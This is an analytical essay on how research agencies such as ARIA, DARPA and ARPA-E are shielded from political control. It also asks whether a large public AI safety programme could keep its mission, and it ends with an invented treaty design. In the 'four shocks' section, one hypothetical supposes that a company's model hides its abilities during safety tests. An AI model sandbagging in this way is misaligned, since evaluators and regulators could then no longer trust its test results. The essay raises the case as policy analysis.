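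No committee at ARIA can veto a programme, because Gur feared that committees would choose cautious research. ARIA's board oversees its finances and procedures but does not choose projects. For a programme on ways to cool the climate, ARIA set up a committee of international experts. They can see all the information about the programme's projects and voice concerns publicly without permission, but they cannot stop a project.

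ARIA also has unusual financial freedom. The government approved one business case for the whole agency, so ARIA can draw funds as needed without defending each programme to the Treasury. Its chair, Matt Clifford, told the committee that nobody had asked ARIA for savings the year before, when the Treasury was looking for cuts across government. By then ARIA had committed about £450 million. But the committee's chair cited a report that it had spent only £16.5 million on research in two years, and almost £600 million of its budget remained. Gur said this was normal for programmes that pay out over several years, though a chancellor short of money might still see the unspent funds as an easy saving.

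ARIA's climate programme drew public protests, some based on false claims about toxic chemicals. Clifford said that technology secretary Peter Kyle gave an "extremely robust defence of ARIA's independence", and the programme continued. A few months earlier, Kyle had removed bias from the UK institute's remit. He had the legal power to change the institute's work but not ARIA's programmes, though he may also have preferred the climate research to the work on bias.

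### What the ARIA Act protects

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* limits ministers' control over ARIA's research but leaves them considerable power over its money and its board.

| Subject | Protection for ARIA | Power that remains with ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | ARIA may fund any science or technology, in Britain or abroad | None over individual projects, except on national security grounds |
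| Failure | ARIA may give particular weight to research with "a high risk of failure" | None |
| Money | None; the act names no minimum | They may make grants and attach conditions |
| National security | None | They may give ARIA binding directions |
| Executives | The chair appoints them, except for the first chief executive | They may block or dismiss an executive only on national security grounds |
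| Chair and most other non-executives | Fixed terms of appointment | They may appoint them, and dismiss them on any grounds they consider appropriate |
| Dissolution | Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by regulation for ten years | From February 2032 they can, if both Houses of Parliament agree |
| Information | Limited exceptions for personal data and legal advice | They may demand information from ARIA |

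The dismissal rules leave ministers an indirect way to control ARIA. A minister who disliked its research could not order the chief executive to change it, but could legally replace the chair, who appoints the next chief executive. Chief executives can serve at most two terms of up to five years each, so the minister might have to wait for the post to open. This would be slower and more visible than Kyle's change to the UK institute's remit.

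The national security exception is also broad. A minister may direct ARIA when it is "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and the act does not define national security. This matters much more for AI than for research on crops, because British ministers now treat loss of control over AI as a security risk. Treating it that way may have protected research on loss of control at the UK institute, but it could give a minister legal grounds to redirect or silence such research at ARIA. There is no public record of a minister using this power.

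The ten-year rule stops ministers from closing ARIA, but Parliament could repeal the act at any time. Ministers could also leave ARIA open but stop funding it. The government initially promised at least £800 million over four years, according to Marks & Clerk's *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light*, but that spending commitment is not in the act.

ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law because Parliament did not add it to the list of bodies the law covers. Hansard's *ARIA* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the agency must still answer requests for environmental information. Clifford defended the exemption by saying that it spares a small agency paperwork and that ARIA publishes a great deal voluntarily. But DARPA is subject to freedom of information law and has stayed flexible. Voluntary publication also gives outsiders only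 what ARIA's managers choose to release, which makes mission drift harder to detect.

The act does not commit ARIA to AI safety or any other subject. ARIA must consider the desirability of benefiting Britain through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life, and the word "or" lets its managers emphasise any of the three. The act therefore protects the managers' judgement, whatever they decide to study.

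### Safeguarded AI

ARIA published its original plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024 under David Dalrymple, a programme director known as davidad. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety. He also hoped to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each action or design against such a guarantee.

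The method depends on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. For a power grid, people and AI systems would first write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves. They would then write a specification of what counts as acceptable, such as a limit on how much a new controller may add to the risk of a blackout. An AI system would design the controller and produce a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program would then check the certificate.

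Finding a certificate may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. However, the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model left out the effect of a heatwave on power lines, the grid could still fail even if the proof were flawless.

The programme originally had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, specialised AI systems that could use the tools, and applications. It has since changed four times:

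- In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition for a team to develop the specialised AI. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, reports that the £18 million set aside for this went to the tools.
- ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and supply chains, and made cybersecurity the main focus. Projects from the first round continued.
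- Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.
- The revised plan dropped the goal of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers and replaced it with "societal resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand the dangers that advanced AI creates.

The new plan is to enable large numbers of AI agents to write software that comes with proofs of correctness. One possible demonstration is a verified firewall to protect power and water systems that communicate over the internet. An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, used verified software to protect a helicopter from hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, succeeded Gur as ARIA's chief executive.

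As of late 2026, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is still running and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA had committed all the money for tools by May. Teams can apply for the remaining money at any time. According to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, staff review applications every quarter but may fund none of them. ARIA has also moved the programme from a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

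### Whether politics changed the programme

Public evidence suggests that ARIA's own staff made these changes. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recounts telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would probably not find a team worth funding. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the skills the money was meant to develop. Rowstron suggested stopping the competition immediately. They called Gur, who replied, "Great, let's do it."

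This is ARIA's own account, and an agency might not admit that it had given in to a minister. But the account fits what happened to AI models in 2025, and the programme kept its £59 million. A minister who wanted to end safety research would have had little reason to let ARIA spend the same money on tools for the same purpose.

Politics did have an indirect effect. One of Ammann's two reasons for the new plan is that international agreement has become less likely, which reflects choices by governments. ARIA also turned to cybersecurity as British and American officials were growing more worried about AI-assisted attacks. Its staff may have been responding to the same events as the officials, and nobody has published evidence that officials instructed them to make the change.

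It is less clear whether the programme has drifted. Its first plan was to make powerful AI safe to use, while much of its current work is on protecting computers from attackers, which is closer to the security aim. Yet the tools could serve both aims, and the plan still includes research on how people can oversee AI agents that work much faster than they do. ARIA also funds work on who should decide what level of risk is acceptable, which a purely military programme might leave out. The programme appears to have moved part of the way from safety toward security, for technical reasons that its leaders explained publicly.

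ARIA's insulation from politics did not slow this change. Four people decided what to do with £18 million in two conversations, without needing the consent of any outside group. Their decision was probably a good one, since the money would otherwise have gone to something that companies were about to build anyway. But a director who had lost interest in safety could have redirected the programme just as quickly. ARIA's rules keep ministers out of such decisions but do not specify which purposes its staff must preserve.

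### DARPA's dependence on the military

DARPA has less legal protection than ARIA. The defence secretary created it by directive and can replace its director at any time, and Congress decides its budget every year. However, DARPA's reputation makes it hard to overrule. The US military, a powerful customer that wants new weapons, sensors and communications, can also defend the agency in budget disputes.

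That customer also limits what DARPA can study. In 1969 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, won an amendment that barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". He thought the military had too much influence over American science and wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic research. A year later Congress loosened the wording to require only a potential relationship, but officials had already begun to look for clearer military uses.

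The agency, then called ARPA, handed its network of university materials laboratories to the National Science Foundation in 1972, and they survived because that civilian agency was willing to take them. By the mid-1970s ARPA's managers were asking AI researchers for practical military results, and the agency ended a large speech recognition project. The Mansfield amendments contributed to these changes by giving officials a reason to reject long-term work with no obvious military purpose. Tight defence budgets after the Vietnam War and the preferences of new directors also played a part.

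DARPA's name changed with the politics of the time. The Defense Department added "Defense" in 1972. In 1990, under President George H. W. Bush, officials removed the agency's director, Craig Fields, after he invested in a small semiconductor company, which some of them saw as improper interference in the market. President Clinton's administration dropped "Defense" from the name in 1993 to show that the agency would also support commercial technology and help American industry compete. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they cut the agency's main programme for joint military and commercial research, and in 1996 Congress restored "Defense" to the name.

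So DARPA has mostly been free to decide how to serve the military. That freedom has supported a great deal of basic science, because almost anything from weather forecasting to computer networks can have a military purpose. HACMS shows that research that makes civilian systems safer can have one too. Research on bias, or on how to stop a company's chatbot from manipulating people, would be harder to justify to the military.

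### Why ARPA-E survived and HSARPA did not thrive

The US government has copied DARPA several times, with mixed results. Congress authorised the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. All four budgets that President Trump proposed in his first term would have closed it. Congress refused each time and raised the agency's funding from $306 million in fiscal year 2017 to $427 million in 2021. In 2017 the Energy Department withheld $91 million in anticipation of the closure. Congress's auditors found that the department had broken the law, and it released the money.

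The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) also had a statute, which Congress passed in 2002 when it created the Department of Homeland Security. The law authorised $500 million for a research fund in the agency's first year, but HSARPA never received an independent budget on that scale. It was part of a larger science directorate whose heads set its priorities and reorganised it several times. The department's border and transport agencies mainly wanted equipment they could use soon, which left little room for long-term research.

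| | ARPA-E | HSARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Yes | Yes |
| Superior | The energy secretary | The head of a science directorate |
| Budget | Its own line in the annual spending bill | Mostly within the directorate's budget |
| Outside supporters | Universities, energy companies and members of both parties | Few |

ARPA-E and HSARPA both had a statute, so a statute alone does not explain why only ARPA-E flourished. Because ARPA-E had a separate budget, anyone who wanted to cut it had to do so openly, and its grants gave researchers and companies in many states a reason to oppose cuts. This fits Daniel Carpenter's view that varied supporters make an agency harder to overrule. HSARPA's superiors could take away its freedom through internal decisions that few outsiders noticed. But the two agencies also worked in different fields for different departments, so the comparison cannot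 show which difference mattered most.

ARPA-E has survived, but it may not have kept every purpose it began with. Its statute gives it several goals, including lower emissions, less imported energy and greater efficiency. This range helps it find supporters in both parties, but it also lets a new director stop research on emissions without breaking the law.

### The accountability objection

The main argument against insulating research agencies is democratic. It has three premises and a conclusion:

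1. Elected governments should decide what public money pays for.
2. Insulation makes it harder for a newly elected government to change what an agency pays for.
3. The agency's founders may have chosen a mistaken mission, or events may have made a good one obsolete.
4. Insulation can therefore make voters keep paying for a mistaken mission after they have elected a government that wants to end it.

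Few people would dispute that elected governments should direct public money, but they can do so at different levels. Parliament decided that ARIA should exist, and ministers decide how much money it gets. Neither chooses between two robotics proposals, and few voters would want them to. The objection that politicians should control public spending is much stronger against an agency that could also set its own budget.

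The claim about a newly elected government is only partly true of ARIA, since Parliament can repeal the act. American politicians have also ended individual DARPA projects. In 2003, after protests about privacy, Congress stopped funding a project to search personal data for signs of terrorism. In these cases, insulation makes politicians act openly and take responsibility, which is arguably more democratic than quietly instructing an agency's head.

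The hardest part of the objection to answer is that the mission itself may be mistaken. Long-term research often looks like a failure for years. Gur gave the example of DARPA's funding for mRNA technology, which proved its value only about a decade later, in the Covid-19 pandemic. But a bad programme can also look like a failure for years, and its leaders can always ask for more time. The Safeguarded AI competition would have been a waste if ARIA's staff had felt bound to the original plan.

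Defenders of insulation usually respond by proposing fixed review dates. An example with invented numbers shows why these can help. Suppose 100 programmes each need ten years, and 80 have sound missions while 20 have mistaken ones. If politicians cancel a tenth of the remaining programmes every year without regard to merit, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) finish, or 28 sound programmes and 7 mistaken ones. With complete insulation, all 100 finish, including the 20 with mistaken missions.

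Now suppose the programmes face only one review, in the fifth year, which stops three-quarters of the mistaken programmes and a tenth of the sound ones. Then 72 sound programmes and 5 mistaken ones finish. If the reviewers cannot tell the difference and stop half of each, 40 sound programmes and 10 mistaken ones finish. Real politicians do not cancel programmes at random, so the example exaggerates the case against yearly decisions. But it does show that a review is of little use unless the reviewers can recognise a mistaken mission.

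ARIA cannot be dissolved by regulation until February 2032, but the act does not require anyone to review the agency then. The fixed end dates of its programmes work better as reviews because somebody has to actively decide to continue. But Allison Gardner, a Labour MP and former researcher, told Gur that three years may be barely long enough to get an experiment running. Clifford replied that if nobody else wants to fund the work after three to five years, the programme has failed. That test is reasonable for a technology with customers but harsher for research on loss of control, which may have few funders apart from governments and charities, though the UK institute's Alignment Project is one.

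Published results can help reviewers judge well. ARIA publishes its plans before it funds a programme, and for climate cooling it also published proposals and contracts. Dalrymple's account of the cancelled competition names who made the decision and gives their reasons. The US government has disclosed less about its AI centre's publication limits. But ARIA chose to publish that account, whereas a legal duty to report why a programme stopped would also bind a less open successor.

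The remaining reply is that Parliament oversees ARIA. Auditors examine its accounts, ministers have to lay its annual report before Parliament, and committees of both Houses question its leaders. But politicians can use hearings to push an agency toward their own priorities. In 2025 MPs asked Gur why more than half of ARIA's funding went to London and the south-east. In September 2026 Paul Drayson, a former science minister, pressed Fisher on why most of ARIA's investment partners were American, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). He feared that foreign investors would profit from British discoveries. These are fair questions about public money, but they also put pressure on ARIA to serve the competitiveness aim.

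Oversight worked faster on a conflict of interest. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford planned to join Anthropic while remaining ARIA's chair. They decided that he could do both if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company, according to a letter from the science minister to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (McDonald, 2026). The news became public on 2 September. Two days later the committee's chair wrote to the government that the plan created "a clear conflict of interest", and two days after that Clifford resigned. He agreed to stay until 6 November, and ARIA could not form any partnership with Anthropic until then. The rules that limit ministers' power over ARIA had given it no special protection against company influence, and officials had been content to manage the conflict privately until the public found out.

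## Whether a large public AI safety programme could keep its mission

The UK institute's £66 million a year and ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme are small by the standards of government science. Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have proposed AI safety programmes many times larger. Their usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Most proposals describe the work in some detail but include little about how to keep a later government from changing it.

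### The main proposals

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), an early American proposal, suggested spending several billion dollars, much of it on secure government data centres disconnected from outside networks. Officials in the Energy Department or NIST would make the leading companies cooperate on safety and do their riskiest training in these centres. The government would also build models far more powerful than companies could profitably train, so that researchers could discover their dangers years early. Hammond included no rule to stop a later president from using those models for other purposes. The same month, *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), a sociologist's article in Salon, called for an international project "even more ambitious" than the original Manhattan Project.

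*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, with its own engineers and computers and access to companies' models. It would need "exceptional leaders and governance structures" to stay focused on the most important questions, but the paper does not describe them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a treaty that would make one secure international facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. If its researchers could not prove a model safe, they would stop building until they had new evidence. This is a strong safety rule, but the paper does not address whether governments would agree to the treaty.

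The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *CERN for AI* traces the idea of a "CERN for AI" to a 2017 speech by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Supporters of the idea want different things from it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes between a centre that lends computing power to any large AI project, one that works on medicine or clean energy, and one that studies safety. Governments could join the same project for different purposes, and each would then see the others' plans as drift.

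*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for protecting a mission. It proposes that European countries and a few partners spend €30–35 billion over three years on trustworthy AI. An independent Mission Alignment Board would audit the organisation and publish parts of its audits without interference from managers. It would also write a plan for which new checks to introduce when AI reaches certain capabilities. Major strategic decisions could require separate supermajorities of all members and of the founders, which would let the founders protect the original mission. But the board would only advise, and political representatives of the member countries would keep control.

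Petropoulos and colleagues also think the institution must strengthen Europe's economy and security to justify its existence. In the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI press release*, Pataki presented the project as perhaps the EU's last chance to catch up with foreign developers. The Mission Alignment Board would therefore guard a mission that already includes competitiveness.

Two smaller American proposals come from the Federation of American Scientists. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would enlarge the US centre, with money guaranteed for several years and an outside review after three. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* would create a laboratory run by an outside contractor for the Commerce Department. The second proposal justifies research on AI's reliability partly on the grounds that it would support exports,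 and acknowledges that existing laboratories of this type have suffered from mission creep.

| Proposal | Size | Who would control it | Protection for the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's Manhattan Project | Several billion dollars | US Energy Department or NIST | None |
| AI Safety Project | Not stated | Governments, possibly with companies and civil society | Good governance, without details |
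| MAGIC | Not stated | Treaty members | Work stops if researchers cannot prove a model safe |
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | European states and partners | Mission board, partly public audits, supermajorities |
| Enlarged US centre | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | US Commerce Department | Multi-year money, five-year authorisation, outside review |
| National AI Laboratory | From a few tens of millions of dollars a year | Contractor for the US Commerce Department | Freedom to choose research methods |

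Other writers assume that governments will take control of AI development itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. It gives first priority to having the project keep checking how hard alignment is proving to be. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 while large numbers of AI systems do alignment research. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause could continue indefinitely if that research failed. Both plans make further AI progress depend on results in safety research, which protects the mission better than a general promise to put safety first.

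### Why size might make drift likelier

There is a serious argument that a large programme would lose its safety mission more easily than a small one:

1. A programme with billions to spend attracts agencies, companies and politicians with other aims.
2. Its computers and staff are also useful for building more powerful AI.
3. Some safety research itself makes AI more capable.
4. When a rival country pulls ahead, officials will think it urgent to use the programme to catch up.
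5. A large programme is therefore more likely than a small one to drift from safety.

A larger budget would attract more political interest. Few ministers would fight over the US centre's $10 million a year, but several billion dollars could pay for a new industry in a minister's constituency. Companies would also want a say. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) both warn that a large safety project could weaken safety research inside the companies, and suggest giving company researchers part-time posts in the project. This would bring in expertise, but also people with an interest in what the project studies and publishes.

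People who receive money from a programme may defend it, as ARPA-E's supporters did, but they will be defending their own grants. The choice of early grants would therefore matter a great deal. If most of the early money went to projects that used AI to design drugs, the programme would gain allies who had no reason to object if it dropped research on loss of control.

How easily officials could divert the computers depends on what the programme builds. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for the US centre cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to test frontier models. Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000. A minister who seized the testing cluster would gain almost nothing in a race to build better models. Hammond's data centres, by contrast, would be designed to train the world's most powerful models,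 so a government could use them in such a race immediately.

A large programme could also attract excellent researchers, whose reputation might protect it in the way Daniel Carpenter describes. They could threaten to leave if the government changed the programme's purpose. But they would also know how to build more powerful models, and some might prefer to do that.

Safety research sometimes improves capabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly as alignment research. Companies later used it to turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that their consortium might invent safer designs that, if released, would make the largest existing models much more powerful. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists in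 member countries.

This problem also exists in small programmes, so it is a weak argument against size. A large budget may help, because it can pay for research with no commercial value. Hammond points out that companies are not racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that perform worse but are easier to understand. A government could fund such models, and they would be of little use to an official who wanted to overtake a rival.

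Rivalry is the strongest part of the argument. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, as Lawfare recounted. If a safety programme already had the computers and engineers for this, redirecting it would be faster than starting a new one. Defenders of a large programme can reply that its buildings, contracts and international agreements would slow a hasty change. They can also argue that government experts who understood the dangers could persuade a president that there is no advantage in being first to build a system nobody controls. Another Lawfare article suggests that the United States could seek dominance "by understanding AI". That could bring in money for research on how models work, but the funding would be secure only as long as politicians thought the research helped the country win.

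A large programme is probably harder to close than a small one, and more tempting to redirect. A government that inherited one would probably keep the staff and computers but change what they were used for.

A large programme that had drifted might still do more for safety than a small one that had not. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a programme spends $200 million a year on safety and $800 million on building more powerful AI. Its safety spending alone would be more than twice the UK institute's whole budget of about $86 million. But if each dollar spent on more powerful AI undid more than about 14 cents' worth of safety work, the institute would do more for safety. At 14 cents, the losses would come to $112 million, leaving a net $88 million of safety work. Nobody knows the real figure, but this is why a programme that combines safety research with something harmless, such as weather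 forecasting, is much less worrying than one that also races to build stronger models.

### What the Genesis Mission shows

The United States already has a very large public AI programme. In November 2025 President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and described a "race for global technology dominance". The Energy Department is to connect the government's supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train models, and build AI agents that carry out research.

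The programme grew quickly, and by July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined, with over $5 billion in commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The announcement lists 18 scientific challenges, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of nuclear weapon components. None is about making AI itself safer. For comparison, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reported that the spending bill for fiscal year 2026 set aside up to $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement.

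Genesis supports both the fear that money attracts claimants and the hope that it creates allies. The Energy Department's call for projects drew the largest response in the department's history, according to The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) stressed that the 278 projects it chose spanned all 50 states, and reported more than $800 million in support from its partners and a $1 billion partnership with Japan. A president who ended the programme would now disappoint a great many people.

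But its allies have little control over its purpose. The energy secretary may put a political appointee in charge of daily operations, and has to update the list of challenges every year to reflect the administration's research priorities, among other things. Annual reports to the president cover measurable scientific advances, partnerships and commercial uses. These rules are reasonable for a programme meant to serve a government's current scientific priorities, but they would also allow a safety programme to remove loss of control from its list of challenges at the next annual update.

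Some of the money may also not be new, because Genesis depends on contributions from existing agencies. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The administration asked Congress for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation, down from about $8.8 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. A favoured programme can grow while other research is cut. An AI safety programme could be favoured or cut, depending on who was president.

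### Four precedents

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One important difference is that governments controlled the early atomic programmes, whereas companies build today's leading AI models. But past large scientific projects can still show how well different ways of holding a project to its purpose have worked.

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was far from building one, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project continued without slowing down, tested a bomb in July and supplied the two that the United States dropped on Japan in August. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left, in late 1944, once he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a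 bomb.

Whether this was mission drift depends on whose purpose counts. The army wanted a weapon to win the war, and its planners had discussed a Japanese target as early as 1943, so its mission never changed. Scientists like Rotblat considered the mission over, but nobody had written their reason for joining into the project's orders. If the founders of a safety programme would want it to stop under certain conditions, they should write those conditions into its charter before it has thousands of employees and an almost finished product.

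CERN's founders were much more explicit. The convention that created the laboratory in 1954 forbids work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Every member state must consent in writing to any amendment, so a single government can block a change of purpose. CERN has kept to fundamental physics for more than 70 years.

But the clause has been fairly easy to obey, because a particle collider has few uses outside physics and militaries have seldom wanted one. A large cluster of AI chips can train a safer model one week and a better hacking system the next. CERN's rules might also hold for an AI laboratory, but its members would be far more tempted to break or abandon them.

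Since the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, its statute has required it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that countries do not use its help for military purposes. This resembles the dual mandate that caused so much trouble in American agencies, but it was also a bargain, because many countries accepted inspections partly to get help with reactors, medicine and farming. Compulsory contributions pay for most of the inspections, while voluntary contributions largely fund technical help, so a country that wants more promotion cannot easily take the money from inspections.

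Some AI proposals contain a similar bargain. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing the economic benefits of their consortium's AI among its members, and the AI Safety Project could license its commercially valuable inventions to members. Perhaps few countries would join without such benefits, but the benefits would also give members a reason to press for useful products sooner. The programme would therefore need separate budgets for safety and for those products.

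Reserving part of a programme's budget can guarantee that research happens without ensuring that anyone acts on it. In the Human Genome Project, which began in the United States in 1990, the National Institutes of Health first set aside 3% of its budget for the project to study the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. It later set aside 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The funding continued through changes of government and created a field of research that had barely existed, but critics complained that it had little influence on policy or on the geneticists' own work.

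Reserving 5% of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion for AI safety would provide $250 million, enough to fund the US centre for 25 years at its current appropriation.

### One design and four shocks

An invented programme can show how these protections would work together. Suppose the United States and four other countries sign a treaty and spend $2 billion a year on research into the dangers of advanced AI. The United States pays half and the others pay $250 million each, always two years in advance. The treaty has four main rules:

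- The programme may work only on making AI safer, and may not train models more capable than those companies already have.
- At least 40% of its spending goes to research on loss of control.
- It publishes a summary of every test within 90 days, without details that would help an attacker.
- Independent reviewers examine the whole programme in its fifth year.

Changing the treaty needs the consent of all five countries, and they choose the director together.

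If a new American president wanted the programme to help American companies compete, the president could not rewrite its charter or replace its director without the other funding states. This would protect the programme from the quick changes that ministers made at the UK institute and the US centre. The president could still stop American funding, but the advance payments would give the programme two years to find new members or plan to run on half its income.

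The form of funding also matters. In 2026 the US administration proposed that political appointees review every discretionary federal grant before an agency issued it, and the Federation of American Scientists opposed the rule. If the United States funded individual projects through such grants, its appointees could reject the ones they disliked. A single payment to the programme would avoid this. The drawbacks are that American voters would keep paying, for up to two years, for something their new government did not want, and that any one member could also block a sensible change to the charter.

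If a Chinese company released a model well ahead of any American one, and officials wanted the programme's engineers and computers to help catch up, the narrow charter would be the most useful protection because it forbids that work. Reserving 40% of the budget would help much less, since officials could leave the money alone and borrow the computers at night. To prevent that, the treaty would need to reserve computing time and staff as well as money.

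The Human Genome Project faced a similar shock in 1998, when a new company, Celera, announced that it would finish the genome years before the public project. The public scientists sped up their work and changed their schedule, but they kept releasing their data every day for anyone to use. However, they were under pressure to reach their existing goal faster, whereas an AI safety programme would be under pressure to adopt a new one.

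The narrow charter could stop the programme from building the systems it most needed to understand. Members might also leave and take their best researchers with them. As a compromise, the charter could allow an exception for a fixed period if four of the five members agreed and the reasons were made public. A frightened government would then be less likely to abandon the treaty altogether, but the exception might be renewed, since governments often extend emergency measures.

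Suppose that after a recession the United States cuts its contribution from $1 billion to $400 million and one other country leaves. The advance payments delay the effect for two years. Income then falls to $1.15 billion, and the 40% rule guarantees $460 million for research on loss of control, down from $800 million. If the treaty had instead reserved a fixed $800 million for that research, only $350 million would remain for computers, testing and everything else, which might be too little for the research to continue. A percentage reduces this risk by spreading the cut across all the programme's work.

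Having several funders also helps here, because they are unlikely to all cut funding at once. Spain left CERN in 1969 and did not return until 1983, but the laboratory carried on. However, advance payments create a large unspent balance, which could tempt finance ministers, as ARIA's might. The reserved share also prevents managers from moving money to a new danger, such as a sudden rise in AI-assisted biological attacks. The fifth-year review could correct the percentage, although a review during a recession might lead to more cuts instead.

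Suppose testers discover that a model a leading American company is about to launch hides its abilities during safety tests, and American officials ask the director to keep the result private. The duty to publish helps most here, because it means the director cannot agree to this. The officials would have to break the treaty openly or persuade four other governments to change it.

The programme could publish its findings within 90 days and still miss the launch, so it would also need to share them with every member government at once. More people would then know about a dangerous weakness before the company had fixed it, and the company might refuse to provide its next model. The treaty could require members to pass laws that compel access, as the EU has done, but such laws would make it harder to persuade the United States to join.

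The fifth-year review could make mission drift more likely, because an angry government could use it to demand changes. The largest funder would have the most power to do so. If all five countries paid $250 million each, none could threaten to withdraw half the budget, but the programme would have $1.25 billion a year instead of $2 billion.
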